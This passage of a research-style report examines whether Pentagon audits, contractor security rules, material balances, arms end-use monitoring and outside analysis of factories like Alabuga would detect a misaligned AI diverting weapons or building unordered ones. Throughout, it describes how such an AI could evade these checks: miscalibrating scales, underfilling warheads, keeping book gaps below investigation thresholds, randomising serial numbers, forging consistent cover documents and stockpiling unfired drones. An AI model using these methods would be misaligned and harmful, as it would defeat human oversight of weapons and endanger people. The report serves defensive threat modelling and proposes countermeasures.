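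The outside assessments are now on hold. MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* reports that on July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended a rule that would have required certification for many contracts from November 10. Contractors must still protect the data and assess themselves. National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2* explains that program offices may not require outside or government certification during the pause, though the government still carries out selected assessments.

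The Pentagon wanted to get new weapons faster and reduce costs for small firms. In MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*, the head of a five-person company puts the cost of preparing for and passing an assessment at just under $200,000, or nearly $40,000 per employee.

Self-assessment works only if companies do it honestly and competently. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) describes a case against two related companies, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace. The Justice Department alleged that they submitted inaccurate assessments and kept manufacturing and quality documents with a cloud provider without making sure it met the security requirements. It also alleged that for much of the period from 2018 to 2024 they had no proper security plan, the document in which an assessor would have read about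 their factory equipment. The companies settled in November 2026, so no court tested the allegations, and the government did not identify any break-in.

### What auditors found

Public audits of military equipment show that people often don't think of production machines as computers that need protection. The Pentagon inspector general's *Audit of the Cybersecurity of Department of Defense Additive Manufacturing Systems* (2021) found that five sites did not consistently protect their 3D printers and design files from unauthorized changes, because users considered the printers "tools". The auditors warned that altered files could affect the strength of the printed parts. CyberScoop reported that 35 of the 46 computers attached to the printers had gone more than five years without an update. Officials agreed to update them, and the printers may be much better protected now.

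A newer audit suggests that finding weaknesses is easier than fixing them. DoW OIG's *Audit of Cyber Vulnerabilities Impacting Department of the Air Force* (2026) checked whether five bases had dealt with problems that earlier assessments found in their control systems. The bases had made progress, but some problems remained because none had enough staff with the necessary expertise. These systems run infrastructure such as power and water, not production lines, but a small weapons supplier could easily have the same shortage of experts.

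Updating factory equipment also carries risks. The Department of War's *DoW Control Systems/Operational Technology Security Requirements Guide* (2026) describes an accident at a NASA research facility, where a security update stopped the equipment that monitored a large oven. A fire destroyed the spacecraft hardware inside, and nobody noticed for three and a half hours. Plant managers who have heard of such accidents may prefer not to update machines that are working.

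The same guide says that security in many control systems is minimal compared with ordinary computer systems. It sets requirements for control systems that contractors operate on the department's behalf, with the integrity of those systems as a main objective. These requirements come closer to preventing redirection than rules about confidential drawings do. The guide probably covers government-owned ammunition plants like Scranton, but it is less clear whether it covers a company's own plant, such as Arsenal-1.

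The Army is already rebuilding its plants, which gives it a chance to add better protection. DVIDS describes a 15-year plan, worth more than $18 billion, to modernize 23 depots, arsenals and ammunition plants, including their industrial control networks. According to Federal News Network's *Army’s $15M TMF award bolsters new strategy for securing operational technology*, officials worry that someone could hack or tamper with the systems that control machinery at these sites. The Army received $15 million from a government technology fund to improve security, which is less than 0.1% of the modernization budget, though the larger plan presumably includes some security spending.

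The rules for private contractors may also change. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the Pentagon is considering the resilience of operational technology in its review, and that its chief information officer wants to rely less on assessments at a single point in time. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) says the reform task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps by late October, but outside certification was still on hold in mid-November. If the new rules required assessors to test a plant's controllers and its test stands, they would cover the equipment an AI would most need to control to alter the plant's products.

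## Would the accounts and inspections reveal missing or unordered weapons?

American accounts and inspections would probably reveal a large loss of finished weapons, though perhaps not until a year or more afterward. They are much less likely to reveal weapons that nobody ordered, because nearly every official check starts from a list of what the government bought. A storekeeper who finds 990 missiles when the list shows 1,000 knows something is wrong, but if a plant builds 10 extra missiles and keeps them off the list, every count can still match it.

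### From contract to user

Suppose the Pentagon orders 1,000 attack drones from an American company. Before full production, the company may have to pass a first-article test, in which engineers check that a few early drones meet the specification. The Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA), which oversees contractors for the Pentagon, then reviews the company's quality control and inspects some of the work. When a batch is ready, testers test a sample. They can't fully test every drone because a complete test destroys a one-way attack drone.

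Each drone carries a serial number, but artillery shells usually share a batch number, so nobody can trace a single shell. An inspector signs a receiving report, which lists what the government has accepted, and the company gets paid. A depot then adds the drones to its stock records. If the government later gives some to an ally, the ally promises to guard them and not to pass them on without permission.

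| Step | What it checks | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| First-article test | Early drones meet the specification | The company will build later drones the same way |
| DCMA inspection | The company follows its quality procedures | The company's records cover everything the plant makes |
| Batch acceptance test | A sample works | The sample resembles the rest of the batch |
| Serial number | Each drone has its own identity | Nobody builds drones with no number or a copied one |
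| Receiving report | The government got what it is paying for | Every drone that left the plant is on a report |
| Depot stock count | The drones on the books are on the shelf | The books were complete to begin with |
| Transfer abroad | The recipient still has the drones and guards them | Reports of use and loss are true |

The two tests check whether ordered drones work and don't look for unordered ones. Later audits often have a similar focus. For example, the Pentagon inspector general's *Audit of the U.S. Air Force’s Processes for Providing Supplies and Equipment* (2025) was meant to assess how well the department ensured the quality and timeliness of equipment that the Air Force bought for Ukraine.

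Sampling is also a weak defense against altered drones. If an AI altered 10 of the 1,000 drones and testers picked 20 at random, they would have about an 18 percent chance of picking at least one altered drone. They would then have to test for the hidden function, which they might not know about. If the AI altered all 1,000, every drone in the sample would be altered, but the testers would still need a test that revealed the hidden function.

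Unordered drones could also have an innocent explanation. A company owns what it builds until the government accepts it, and it may build ahead of orders, as Anduril did when it started making Furies before it had a production contract. Twenty extra drones in a company warehouse would not appear in the Pentagon's property records. An inspector who noticed them might assume they were waiting for a customer.

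The company has a better chance of noticing, because the government pays only for what it accepts and the company would bear the cost of anything extra. If each extra drone used $30,000 worth of parts, 20 of them would cost the company $600,000 and bring in no revenue. Unless the AI also ran the finance department, someone there would probably question the expense.

### Balancing the stock

A material balance is a way to find losses without following every item. Its best-developed form comes from nuclear safeguards, the accounting and inspections that check whether anyone has removed uranium or plutonium from a plant. The definition that the Department of Energy uses, which comes from the glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), amounts to:

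Material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

If a plant starts the month with 40 tonnes of explosive, receives 260 tonnes and ships 250 tonnes inside warheads, it should have 50 tonnes left. If staff weigh the stock and find 48 tonnes, 2 tonnes are unaccounted for.

A gap of 2 tonnes doesn't prove theft, because weighing errors could produce it. Suppose the plant uses the 250 tonnes to build 5,000 drones a month, with 50 kilograms of explosive in each. If all the weighing errors together give the balance a standard error, or typical chance error, of 0.5 percent of that amount, the standard error is 1.25 tonnes.

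If the plant's managers accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each month, they should investigate any gap larger than 1.645 standard errors, or about 2.06 tonnes. The gap of 2 tonnes would be slightly too small to trigger an investigation.

A thief who took 2.06 tonnes would have an even chance of escaping notice, since the errors are as likely to shrink the gap as to widen it. For a 95 percent chance of detection, the loss must be another 1.645 standard errors larger, or 3.29 in total. That is 4.1 tonnes, enough for 82 warheads. The plant could therefore lose enough material for dozens of warheads each month without reliable detection.

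More precise scales would make losses easier to detect. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* illustrates this with graphs in which the same loss stands out more when the measurements vary less. With a standard error of 0.1 percent, the plant could reliably detect a loss of about 16 warheads.

Auditors can also add up the results over a longer period. If a thief took 20 warheads a month (one tonne of explosive), each monthly balance would have only a 20 percent chance of triggering an investigation. Over a year, random errors partly cancel out, so the standard error of the total grows to about 4.3 tonnes while the loss grows to 12 tonnes. An annual balance would have roughly an 87 percent chance of triggering an investigation.

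This works only if the errors are random. If one scale always reads low by the same fraction, its errors add up as fast as the theft does. An AI that could make the receiving scale read 0.4 percent low could hide the theft of one tonne a month until someone checked the scale or compared its readings with the supplier's invoices.

The AI could also have the plant fill each warhead 1 percent short. Over 5,000 warheads, this would free 2.5 tonnes of explosive, enough for another 50 warheads. If the records listed a standard 50 kilograms per warhead instead of the measured weight, the balance would still come to zero. Someone would have to weigh the finished warheads to catch the shortfall.

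### Counting engines

Counting avoids measurement error. Each drone needs one engine, and each engine can carry a serial number. If the plant starts the month with 600 engines, receives 5,100 and ships 5,000 in drones, it should have 700 left. If staff count 690, ten are missing, and the list of serial numbers shows which ten.

| What the plant checks each month | Loss it could reliably detect |
|---|---|
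| Explosive, with a 0.5% standard error | 82 warheads |
| Explosive, with a 0.1% standard error | 16 warheads |
| Serial-numbered engines, counted correctly | 1 engine |

For items that people can count, the balance should be exactly zero, and the Department of Energy's glossary treats any gap as a sign of a problem that staff should investigate. The problem may well be a bookkeeping mistake, but one person could check by recounting the stock. At ten seconds an engine, recounting 700 engines would take about two hours.

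An engine count inside the plant can't reveal engines that were never entered in its books. If the plant received 5,110 engines and recorded 5,100, it could build ten extra drones and its books would still balance. The engine maker's shipping list would show the ten missing engines. An auditor therefore has to compare the plant's receipts with its suppliers' shipments, ideally for several parts, since an AI might find another source for one of them.

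That weakness matters more for drones than for nuclear weapons. Few places in the world can produce highly enriched uranium, so inspectors can concentrate on them. Small electric motors are sold everywhere, so a workshop could buy extra ones from a different supplier. The method works better for Geran-sized drones and missiles, because they need engines and large amounts of explosive, which fewer companies make.

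### How well does the Pentagon know what it owns?

The Pentagon has failed all nine of its annual department-wide audits. The inspector general announced the latest result on November 16, 2026. According to *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the chief financial officer said that 14 of the department's 25 separately audited units passed, up from 11 a year earlier, and that they hold 56 percent of its assets. *Pentagon fails audit for ninth consecutive year*, a UA.News article based on Breaking Defense's reporting, puts the number at 12 and says the 56 percent depends on four more units that the department expects to pass by February 2027. The count of 14 may therefore include results that were not yet final.

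The auditors issued a disclaimer of opinion, meaning they couldn't get enough reliable evidence to judge the accounts. A failed audit does not mean that anyone has stolen weapons. Some of the problems, such as bookkeeping for transactions between government offices, have little to do with weapons.

DoW OIG's *The FY 2025 DoW Financial Statement Audit Explained* (2026), which covers the previous year's audit, lists 26 material weaknesses, or serious flaws that could let large errors go unnoticed. Seven of them were about keeping track of assets. Auditors found that property systems often lacked the controls to record the location, condition and value of items accurately. The weaknesses affected ammunition, spare parts and government property that contractors hold.

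The department has been slow to fix these problems. Auditors issued 2,485 notices that year, about 15 percent fewer than the year before, but more than three-quarters repeated earlier notices. For 929 of them, the department had no date for fixing the problem.

Even a clean audit would not show that every weapon was in place, because auditors look for errors large enough to matter in the financial statements. The department values its ammunition, fuel, spare parts and similar supplies at $231 billion. If auditors tolerated a 1 percent error in that figure, $2.3 billion in supplies could be missing, equal to the price of 46,000 drones at $50,000 each. The Marine Corps received a clean opinion for 2023 and kept it even though it still had several material weaknesses.

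How auditors reached their opinion on the Marine Corps may be more useful for finding missing weapons than the opinion itself. They relied less on the Corps' internal controls and more on checking its assets and records directly. The Pentagon is now trying this across the department, and auditors plan to visit every significant installation to count the inventory and check its location and condition. DoW OIG warns that this takes a lot of work and will not by itself repair the controls. But counting missiles in storage gives auditors evidence that an AI can't change by editing a database.

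### Property that contractors hold

The government knows least where it relies on a company's records, as it would with a redirected factory. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found an example in the F-35 fighter program, where the Pentagon owns a worldwide pool of spare parts but contractors manage it and keep the records.

GAO's *F-35 Program* (2023) reports that one contractor had lost, damaged or destroyed more than a million parts since May 2018, worth over $85 million in total. The program office had reviewed less than 2 percent of these losses, and the contractor had left more than 900,000 of the parts unreported to it. The parts averaged $85 each, so most were probably bolts, screws and similar items. But they included 34 actuator doors worth about $94,000 apiece, which the contractor had still not reported nearly three years later.

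The Pentagon tried to change the contract so that the spares would count as government property held by the contractor, which would have brought them into its loss-reporting system. The contractor rejected the change in March 2023. GAO asked for an update in July 2025 and still listed all four of its recommendations as open.

The problem extends beyond the F-35. GAO's *DOD Financial Management* (2023) traces weak accounting for property that the government gives to contractors back to 2001, and says the department has repeatedly moved the date for fixing it. GAO's *DOD Financial Management* (2025) concludes that the department does not effectively monitor whether contractors track and report property they buy on the government's behalf. One of its recommendations was to develop procedures to help ensure that the Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA) follows its existing oversight policies.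 DCMA is also the agency most likely to have someone at the plant if an AI tries to build unordered weapons.

Some contractors keep good records. GAO's *DOD Financial Management* (2026) reports that two Air Force property systems accurately accounted for equipment at selected locations. In one sample, GAO verified all 187 records. Other records were less accurate, including some for equipment a contractor held at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida.

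GAO's equipment audit used two tests that closely match the problems of missing and unordered weapons. In an existence test, the auditor picks an item from the records and tries to find it. A stolen drone would fail this test. In a completeness test, the auditor picks an item on the floor and looks for it in the records, where an unordered drone would be missing. The audit found errors with both tests.

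Completeness tests are harder to do well because an auditor can only select items she can see. The test would miss a hundred unordered drones in a rented warehouse unless she knew about the warehouse. She would be more likely to learn of it from rent or trucking bills than from the property records.

### Weapons sent to Ukraine

Two programs check on American weapons sold or given to other countries. Under Golden Sentry, the Pentagon monitors weapons that the U.S. government sells or gives away. Under Blue Lantern, the State Department checks companies' direct sales to foreign buyers, both before and after it grants an export license. If the State Department chose to check a sale to a foreign customer that an AI had invented, the AI might have to convince an American official that the customer was real. Neither program covers a drone that stays in the United States, or one that Ukraine builds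 and orders for itself.

Some weapons need enhanced monitoring because they contain sensitive technology, are easy to steal or could do serious damage in the wrong hands. They include Javelin and Stinger missiles, Switchblade attack drones and night vision devices. The Pentagon requires them to be stored securely and counted by serial number, first within 90 days and then every year. An item that isn't counted on time is "delinquent."

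By that standard, the Pentagon did badly in the first part of the war. Federal Times (2024), citing the inspector general's findings, reported that about $1 billion of the $1.7 billion in equipment that needed enhanced monitoring in Ukraine was overdue for inventory as of June 2023. The American embassy had closed when Russia invaded, and American staff resumed limited counts inside Ukraine only in October 2022.

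A year later, the delinquent share had fallen from 60 percent to 12 percent, even though the total value had grown to $2.6 billion, according to DoD OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024). The delinquent items were worth $200 million, about 8 percent of the total value, so the 12 percent is presumably a share of the number of items. Ukraine's forces had started sending quarterly inventories, which they could compile with barcode scanners. The American services had also got better at sending serial numbers to the database before shipment.

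Part of the improvement came from recording which weapons were gone. When Ukraine reported missiles as fired, lost or destroyed, American staff moved them to an inactive list, where they no longer counted as delinquent. That is reasonable in a war, but the reports can take a long time to arrive. In Ukraine's inventory for the first quarter of 2024, 49 percent of the items reported as gone had been gone since October 2023 or earlier, some perhaps since the invasion.

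The reports were not always right either. Ukraine's forces listed 421 items as lost, destroyed or used, but later reported that they still had them. These were probably honest mistakes made in wartime, but deliberately false reports could hide stolen missiles or drones taken from a Ukrainian depot.

Inspectors also found serial numbers in Ukraine's inventories that were missing from the American database, including those of night vision devices that the United States itself had sent in 2022 and 2023. Of the items that other countries had passed on to Ukraine, 30 percent had no inventory data in the database. If the database were complete, an unknown serial number would be an alarming sign that someone had built or moved a weapon in secret, but with so many gaps, it was usually safe to assume that someone had not filed the paperwork.

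Monitoring can get worse over time. The Pentagon had records for 69 percent of the items under enhanced monitoring in Israel before the Gaza war, but only 44 percent in November 2024, according to Defense News (2025). The inspector general's staff attributed the drop to staff shortages and changed conditions in the country.

### Late paperwork and proven diversion

The 60 percent figure for Ukraine refers only to late counts. A delinquent missile is missing only if somebody looks for it and can't find it. To show diversion, an investigator would need evidence that someone had taken it, such as its serial number turning up with an arms dealer. The inspector general warned only that high delinquency "may increase the risk of theft or diversion," according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon’s aid to Ukraine poorly tracked and monitored despite improvements*.

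The Pentagon has found no credible evidence that its weapons in Ukraine were illicitly diverted or misused. The Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve's *Operation Atlantic Resolve Including U.S. Government Activities Related to Ukraine* (2026) repeats that assessment for the period up to June 2026. It adds that all the losses Ukraine reported happened in combat, and that weapons captured by Russia don't count as diversion.

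This is more reassuring about large thefts than small ones, since thousands of stolen Javelins would probably have turned up somewhere by now. Embassy staff made 82 visits in the quarter, but that includes virtual visits and meetings. Security rules keep the State Department's law enforcement staff away from the front, so they rely on partners to check equipment there. Their bureau had been without an outside monitor since March 2023 and had only just begun looking for a new one.

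An AI would also have no reason to sell the weapons, and many stolen weapons are discovered because somebody sells them. Drones that sat in a locked building until the AI needed them would leave investigators much less evidence.

### When an AI keeps the books

An AI that supplied all the numbers in a material balance could hide any loss. It would probably not report a gap of exactly zero for the explosive, because real scales never agree that closely. It would know the threshold for an investigation, so it could add a few hundred kilograms of realistic error each month and keep the total below that threshold.

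The Straits Times reports that the Pentagon already uses AI to automate financial reconciliations and documentation, with tools from Palantir and xAI as well as its own software. The Pentagon's chief financial officer says AI lets auditors test more data. That is useful, because software could compare every engine number at a plant with the supplier's list each night, while a human auditor might check 50 a year. There is no sign that these tools have falsified anything. But if the same model prepares the records and checks them, a misaligned model could approve its own false entries. A second copy of the model would not be a fully independent check, because both copies might have the same aims.

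A better arrangement would keep some of the records out of the AI's reach. The engine maker could send its shipping list directly to the auditor, and the plant could do the same with copies of its production records. People could choose sites for surprise visits by lot instead of letting the software choose. At each site, an auditor could write down the serial numbers she finds before seeing the official list. Comparing the two could reveal both missing weapons and unrecorded ones. None of this needs advanced technology, but it does need staff that a busy government may not want to pay for.

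An audit also needs officials who can act on its results. IBTimes UK's *Pete Hegseth Urged To Grant Fraud Crackdown Powers* covers a GAO report of November 30, 2026, which found no written rule that lets the Pentagon's comptroller force the Army, Navy and Air Force to follow financial policy. A board that oversees the department's finances had not been active since September 2025. If an auditor found ten unexplained engines, it might take months to settle who had to explain them.

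Those months matter because the checks only help if they happen before the AI uses the weapons. In a plant that makes 5,000 drones a month, a yearly count could come after 60,000 drones have left the building. A yearly count works for ordinary theft because the police can still arrest the thief afterwards. If an AI planned to use its drones within weeks, the two-hour engine count would have to happen at least every month.

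## Can outsiders detect a weapons factory's expansion and estimate its output?

Outsiders can usually see a large weapons plant grow, and they can estimate its output fairly well once an army starts firing the weapons it makes. Analysts followed the construction of new buildings at Alabuga in satellite images, and two separate methods of estimating Geran drone output in 2025 gave results within about 10 percent of each other. Neither method works on weapons that stay in storage, which is where an AI secretly building a stockpile would presumably keep them.

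### What the satellite images showed

CSIS compared images of Alabuga from October 2021, November 2025 and February 2026. In 2021 the future drone factory was two large halls that builders had started for an earlier project. By early 2026 CSIS counted 17 facilities with up to 116 buildings, including housing. It gives their area as 2.82 million square meters. Most of that is probably land, because the industrial buildings whose sizes it lists total only about 323,000 square meters.

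Analysts can't see inside a factory building, so they infer its purpose from its surroundings. In 2024, builders added two halls beside the factory and connected them to it with covered walkways. In February 2025, they extended the security wall around both halls, which CSIS took as a clear sign that the halls were used in drone production. A year later, parked cars, trucks and tracks in the snow suggested that the factory was busy. CSIS acknowledges that images alone can't confirm how many drones the factory makes, or which types.

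New buildings often give more than a year's warning. CSIS judged one 38,500-square-meter building operational about 20 months after construction began, and two other projects took 16 and 21 months. All three exteriors were complete 9 to 12 months before the buildings came into use. But the two halls beside the factory went up in about six months.

Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty compared images of Russia's Alabuga Special Economic Zone from May 2025 and May 2026 and found that it had grown by 340 hectares, according to Ukrinform's *Alabuga Special Economic Zone, where Russia manufactures Shaheds, expands by 340 hectares* (2026). The images showed new hangars in the north and new housing and industrial buildings in the center. In April 2026, work also began on more than 450 hectares south of the zone, across the M-12 motorway. These figures are for the whole zone, which covered about 5,000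 hectares in 2021, and much of it is unrelated to drones.

Other analysts measured different areas. RBC-Ukraine cites a monitoring channel, Dnipro-Osint, that put the southern site at about 340 hectares. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia expanding drone plant in Alabuga, satellite images show* (2026) reports that the German newspaper Bild put the whole expansion at more than 1,000 hectares, including warehouses and transport links. The analysts may have drawn their boundaries differently, for example around cleared ground or planned roads. Their estimates of what happens indoors deserve more caution, since they differ this much even about land that anyone can photograph.

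### Drones disguised as motorboats

Leaked documents can show what a factory makes, if they are accurate. In February 2024 the hacking group Prana published files that it said it had stolen from a front company for Iran's Revolutionary Guards. In one, Russia agreed to buy the technology and components for 6,000 "Dolphin" boats, according to Defense One's *Russia may be trying to build 10,000 attack drones a year* (2024).

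Defense One compared the cover story, that Alabuga was building boats, with the parts lists. The supposed boats had avionics, jet-assisted take-off and an anti-jamming system. An Alabuga slideshow described them as having a fuselage and elevons, control surfaces on the wings of a tailless aircraft. Another slideshow, on "motor boat production technology", contained several pictures of a propeller-driven aircraft. But the people who wrote some of the other files were more careful. One production schedule listed boat parts, and an analyst who had only that schedule might have believed the cover story.

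Defense One could not confirm that the files were genuine. The files' figure of 6,000 matches the one in documents the Washington Post obtained earlier, but the Post had published that number six months before, so a forger could have copied it. The Post's documents, which the Institute for Science and International Security reviewed for the newspaper, showed the plant about a month behind schedule, according to Israel Hayom's *Documents show Russia making progress on drone building effort* (2023). Wreckage of Russian-made Gerans has since confirmed the main point, that the boats were drones.

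An AI could probably write a more consistent cover story than Alabuga's staff did, because it could change the parts lists, schedules and slideshows together.

### From buildings and launches to output

Floor space is a poor guide to output. The two extra halls increased the main factory's area by 55 percent, from 76,000 to about 118,000 square meters. Alabuga made about 640 strike drones a month in 2024, so a proportional increase would have raised output to about 1,000 a month. Output reached roughly 3,000 a month in 2025, perhaps because Alabuga hired more people, added shifts and moved component work into other buildings.

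Housing shows how many people could work at a site. CSIS estimates that the finished housing can hold 20,000 people. If they all built drones and each drone took 280 to 790 hours of labor, as the 2024 estimates suggest, they could build 4,000 to 11,000 drones a month. Real output is well below that, since many residents must do other work. New dormitories may still be a better sign of coming growth than new halls. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia expands Shahed drone plant in Tatarstan, satellite photos show* (2025) reports that Ukrainian military intelligence considered labor the main bottleneck in Shahed production.

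Job advertisements show what kind of work an employer wants done, but not how many people it hires. They can also hide the purpose of the work. The Alabuga Polytechnic website looked purely educational, but journalists found a hidden page on the same domain that offered military recruits work with attack drones and listed the pay, according to 24 Kanal's *Главный завод по производству "Шахедов" в России стремительно расширяется* (2026).

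An analyst could use trade records to set an upper limit on output, since a plant can't build more drones than it has engines for. The analyst would need to find every engine shipment, including those routed through third countries. The shipments would also have to be labeled accurately, and a supplier that labels drones as boats could also label their engines as boat engines.

Production costs can rule out some claims about output. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine shoots down Russia’s 30000th Shahed drone, slowing Alabuga’s production pace* calculates that at $200,000 per drone, a projected output of 1,000 a day would cost more than $70 billion a year, nearly half of Russia's reported military spending. But the price is uncertain. The Prana files give $193,000, which Defense One says is six times the earlier estimate. At the earlier estimate, 1,000 drones a day would cost about $12 billion a year,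 which Russia could afford much more easily.

Launch counts give a closer estimate, though only over long periods. Albright and colleagues assume that Russia launches every drone Alabuga builds. Ukraine misses some launches, and its totals can include decoys. Stockpiling causes larger errors from month to month. Russia launched an average of 203 drones a day in July 2025 but only 75 a day in early August, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine*. Treating launches as output would imply that production fell by 63 percent within weeks. The Institute suggested that supply problems or preparations for a large attack might explain the drop. By October, launches had recovered to about 5,300 for the month, according to CSIS's *Russia’s Intense Air Campaign in October*.

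Stockpiling matters less over a whole year. Russia launched more than 50,000 drones at Ukraine in 2025, including nearly 30,000 Shahed types from Alabuga and a second plant in Izhevsk, according to Inshe TV's *За рік площа Алабуги, де росіяни виробляють дрони для атак на Україну, збільшилася на 340 га* (2026). That is an average of about 2,500 Shaheds a month.

### Estimating output from serial numbers

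Wreckage shows which model Russia fired and where its parts came from. It may also carry a serial number. If a factory numbers its drones 1, 2, 3 and so on, an analyst can estimate how many it has built from a few wrecks:

N = m + m/k − 1

Here N is the estimated total, m is the highest number found and k is the number of wrecks. The analyst probably hasn't found the last drone made, so the formula adds roughly the average gap between the numbers in the sample to m.

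Suppose Ukrainian soldiers find five wrecked drones with the serial numbers 40, 95, 160, 231 and 300. The estimate of total output is 300 + 60 − 1 = 359. With only five wrecks, a 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 300 to about 546. If the soldiers had found 20 wrecks and the highest number was still 300, the estimate would be 314 and the interval would end at about 348.

The formula assumes that every drone built so far is equally likely to be recovered. This assumption fails when an army fires its drones soon after delivery, because recent wrecks then come mostly from recent production. In that case, the highest serial number recovered may be close to the total built without any correction.

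Allied analysts used serial numbers to estimate German arms production in the Second World War. Ruggles and Brodie (1947), in *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II*, compare their results for tanks with German records captured after the war:

| Month | Tanks built, from German records | Estimate from serial numbers | Estimate from conventional intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
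| June 1940 | 122 | 169 | 1,000 |
| June 1941 | 271 | 244 | 1,550 |
| August 1942 | 342 | 327 | 1,550 |

The estimate for August 1942 was only 4 percent too low, while the conventional intelligence estimate was about four and a half times the true figure. The estimate for June 1940 was nearly 40 percent too high, but still much closer than conventional intelligence.

Besides applying a formula, the analysts had to work out how many tank chassis numbers the German factories had skipped. The factories often left the rest of a block of 100 numbers unused when they changed a tank's design. The analysts had about 1,200 chassis numbers, many from captured log books and repair records. In the sample for one light tank, the Mark II, 42 percent of the numbers fell in the first quarter of a block and only 10 percent in the last, and the analysts used this pattern to estimate the gaps. Gearbox numbers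 were easier to use because they ran in one or two unbroken series.

Some of the other estimates were badly wrong. The analysts estimated that Germany built 18,000 V-1 flying bombs in June and July 1944, when it probably built no more than 6,000. They had counted components, but a shortage of sheet metal was holding up final assembly. They also underestimated assault gun production by 71 percent in 1942, largely because field teams had neglected to record the markings. Their first estimate of V-2 rocket production was 65 percent too low because many early rockets were test models numbered in a separate series.

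A factory can mislead analysts who estimate its output from serial numbers by assigning the numbers at random. If it chose them from one to a million, analysts who recovered five wrecks would typically estimate that it had built about a million drones, even if it had built only 300. They might suspect a trick, but they would have to turn to the numbers on engines or other parts to find the real total. Random numbers are inconvenient for a factory because staff have to look up each drone to recall a faulty batch. An AI that ran the plant could do that instantly. It could also leave the numbers off its extra drones or copy them from ordinary ones.

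### The numbers on the Gerans

Russia apparently made little effort to hide its numbering. The drones from Iran carried the letter M, and Russian engineers later introduced variants marked Ы and К, according to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*. The Ы numbers rose quickly:

| When the wreckage appeared | Highest number | Average increase per month |
|---|---|---|
| Early July 2023 | Ы002 | – |
| Late October 2023 | Ы421 | about 110 |
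| February 2024 | Ы2600 | about 600 |
| Late October 2024 | Ы7069 | about 550 |
| December 2024 | Ы11934 | about 2,600 |
| By mid-July 2025 | Ы30000 | about 2,700 |

FDD's Long War Journal reports the two numbers from 2023. *Moscow ramps up Shahed drone production* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2024) reports those from February and December 2024, and Espreso reports the one from October 2024. The last number comes from *Ukraine downs 30,000th Shahed* (Polonska, 2025).

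The sudden jump at the end of 2024 is suspicious. Production may have grown that fast, but the drone numbered 7069 may also have spent weeks in storage, which would make the October rate too low and the December rate too high. Russia may also have skipped some numbers. Espreso says its December estimate of about 2,000 drones a month holds only if the numbering is sequential.

Serial numbers rose by about 2,700 a month in the first half of 2025, close to the 2,500 a month estimated from launch counts. The two methods have different weaknesses, so this is good evidence that both are roughly right. The December and July serial numbers differ by 18,066, which almost exactly matches the 18,000 drones that Euronews credited to Alabuga for the first half of 2025, but this is weaker evidence because Euronews may well have relied on the same wreckage.

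### How wrong were the earlier estimates?

The table compares four estimates or plans with what outsiders learned later.

| Estimate or plan | Basis | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The plant could open in early 2024 (US government, June 2023) | Satellite images and other intelligence | A wrecked Russian-made drone by July 2023 |
| 226 drones a month in 2024 | Alabuga's contract with Iran | 444 a month from launches, or 640 according to CNN |
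| About 11,000 drones in total by September 2025 (Albright and colleagues) | Launches up to August 2024 | Ы11934 in December 2024 and Ы30000 by July 2025 |
| 1,000 drones a day | Projections in the press | About 330 a day nationwide in October 2026, including decoys |

The first three forecasts in the table were too low. The Moscow Times (2023) reported that the United States shared images of the site when it made its forecast. American officials may have meant output at full production, in which case they were less wrong than the table suggests. Albright and colleagues projected the recent rate forward a year and did not claim that the plant would stop growing, but wreckage suggests that Alabuga passed their total about nine months early and had built nearly three times that total by July 2025.

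Estimates of past output are much more reliable than forecasts, especially when a plant is growing. The errors don't all go in one direction, although Allied intelligence greatly overestimated German tank production and the projection of 1,000 drones a day is about three times too high, even with decoys included. A government that expected outsiders to be wrong in the same way every time could easily overcorrect.

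### What outsiders would miss

The most accurate methods depend on someone using the weapons. Ukraine can count launches and photograph wreckage because Russia fires the drones at it. If an AI kept its drones in a warehouse, outsiders would have to estimate output from buildings, housing, job advertisements and trade records, which is much less precise. The same problem applies to a plant such as Arsenal-1 unless someone shoots down its aircraft and publishes the serial numbers.

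Even good estimates are too rough to reveal a modest diversion. If a plant built 2,700 drones a month and outsiders could estimate that to within 10 percent, someone could divert 270 drones a month, or more than 3,000 a year, without outsiders detecting it.

A factory can also switch products without changing its buildings. Ukrainian military intelligence says that Russia has stopped making the jet-powered Geran-3 and now assembles the newer Geran-4 and Geran-5 at Alabuga, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia builds 3,000 jet drones monthly to counter Ukrainian interceptors, HUR says*. The halls could look the same from above whichever model they make. Wreckage would reveal the new models, but only after Russia had fired them, and it might not reveal a change to a drone's software. Arsenal-1's open floor should make a change of product even harder to see from outside.

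Analysts also have to know where to look. They watch Alabuga closely because leaks and wreckage led them there, but a Ukrainian apartment block with a workshop in its basement looks like any other. Underground plants are harder to monitor. Satellites photographed the construction of Alabuga's underground workshops, but once they are finished, images will probably show little more than the entrances and traffic.

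An AI that needed a large new factory would find it much harder to avoid attention. Analysts could see the construction months before production started and ask the government what the building was for. If the AI had persuaded officials to approve the factory, those officials would have an answer ready. If nobody had approved it, the government could find out by checking its own contracts and sending someone to look inside. Outside analysts usually can't see the contracts and have no right to enter.

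## Could weapons factories grow into a robot industry that needs no people?

Weapons factories could help build a robot industry, but they lack most of what such an industry would need to run without people. Workers at a drone plant can wire motors, cameras and circuit boards, and a shell plant can forge and machine steel. Neither kind of plant makes chips or precision gears. Published estimates suggest that a robot industry could double in size about once a year if machines did all the work. Those estimates assume that capable robots already exist, and people disagree by decades about when AI could do without human workers.

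### What self-sufficient AI would need

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes a milestone that would be reached when an AI population could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. In the full post, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she imagines that everyone suddenly dies. The AI would count as self-sufficient if it could then keep making copies of itself.

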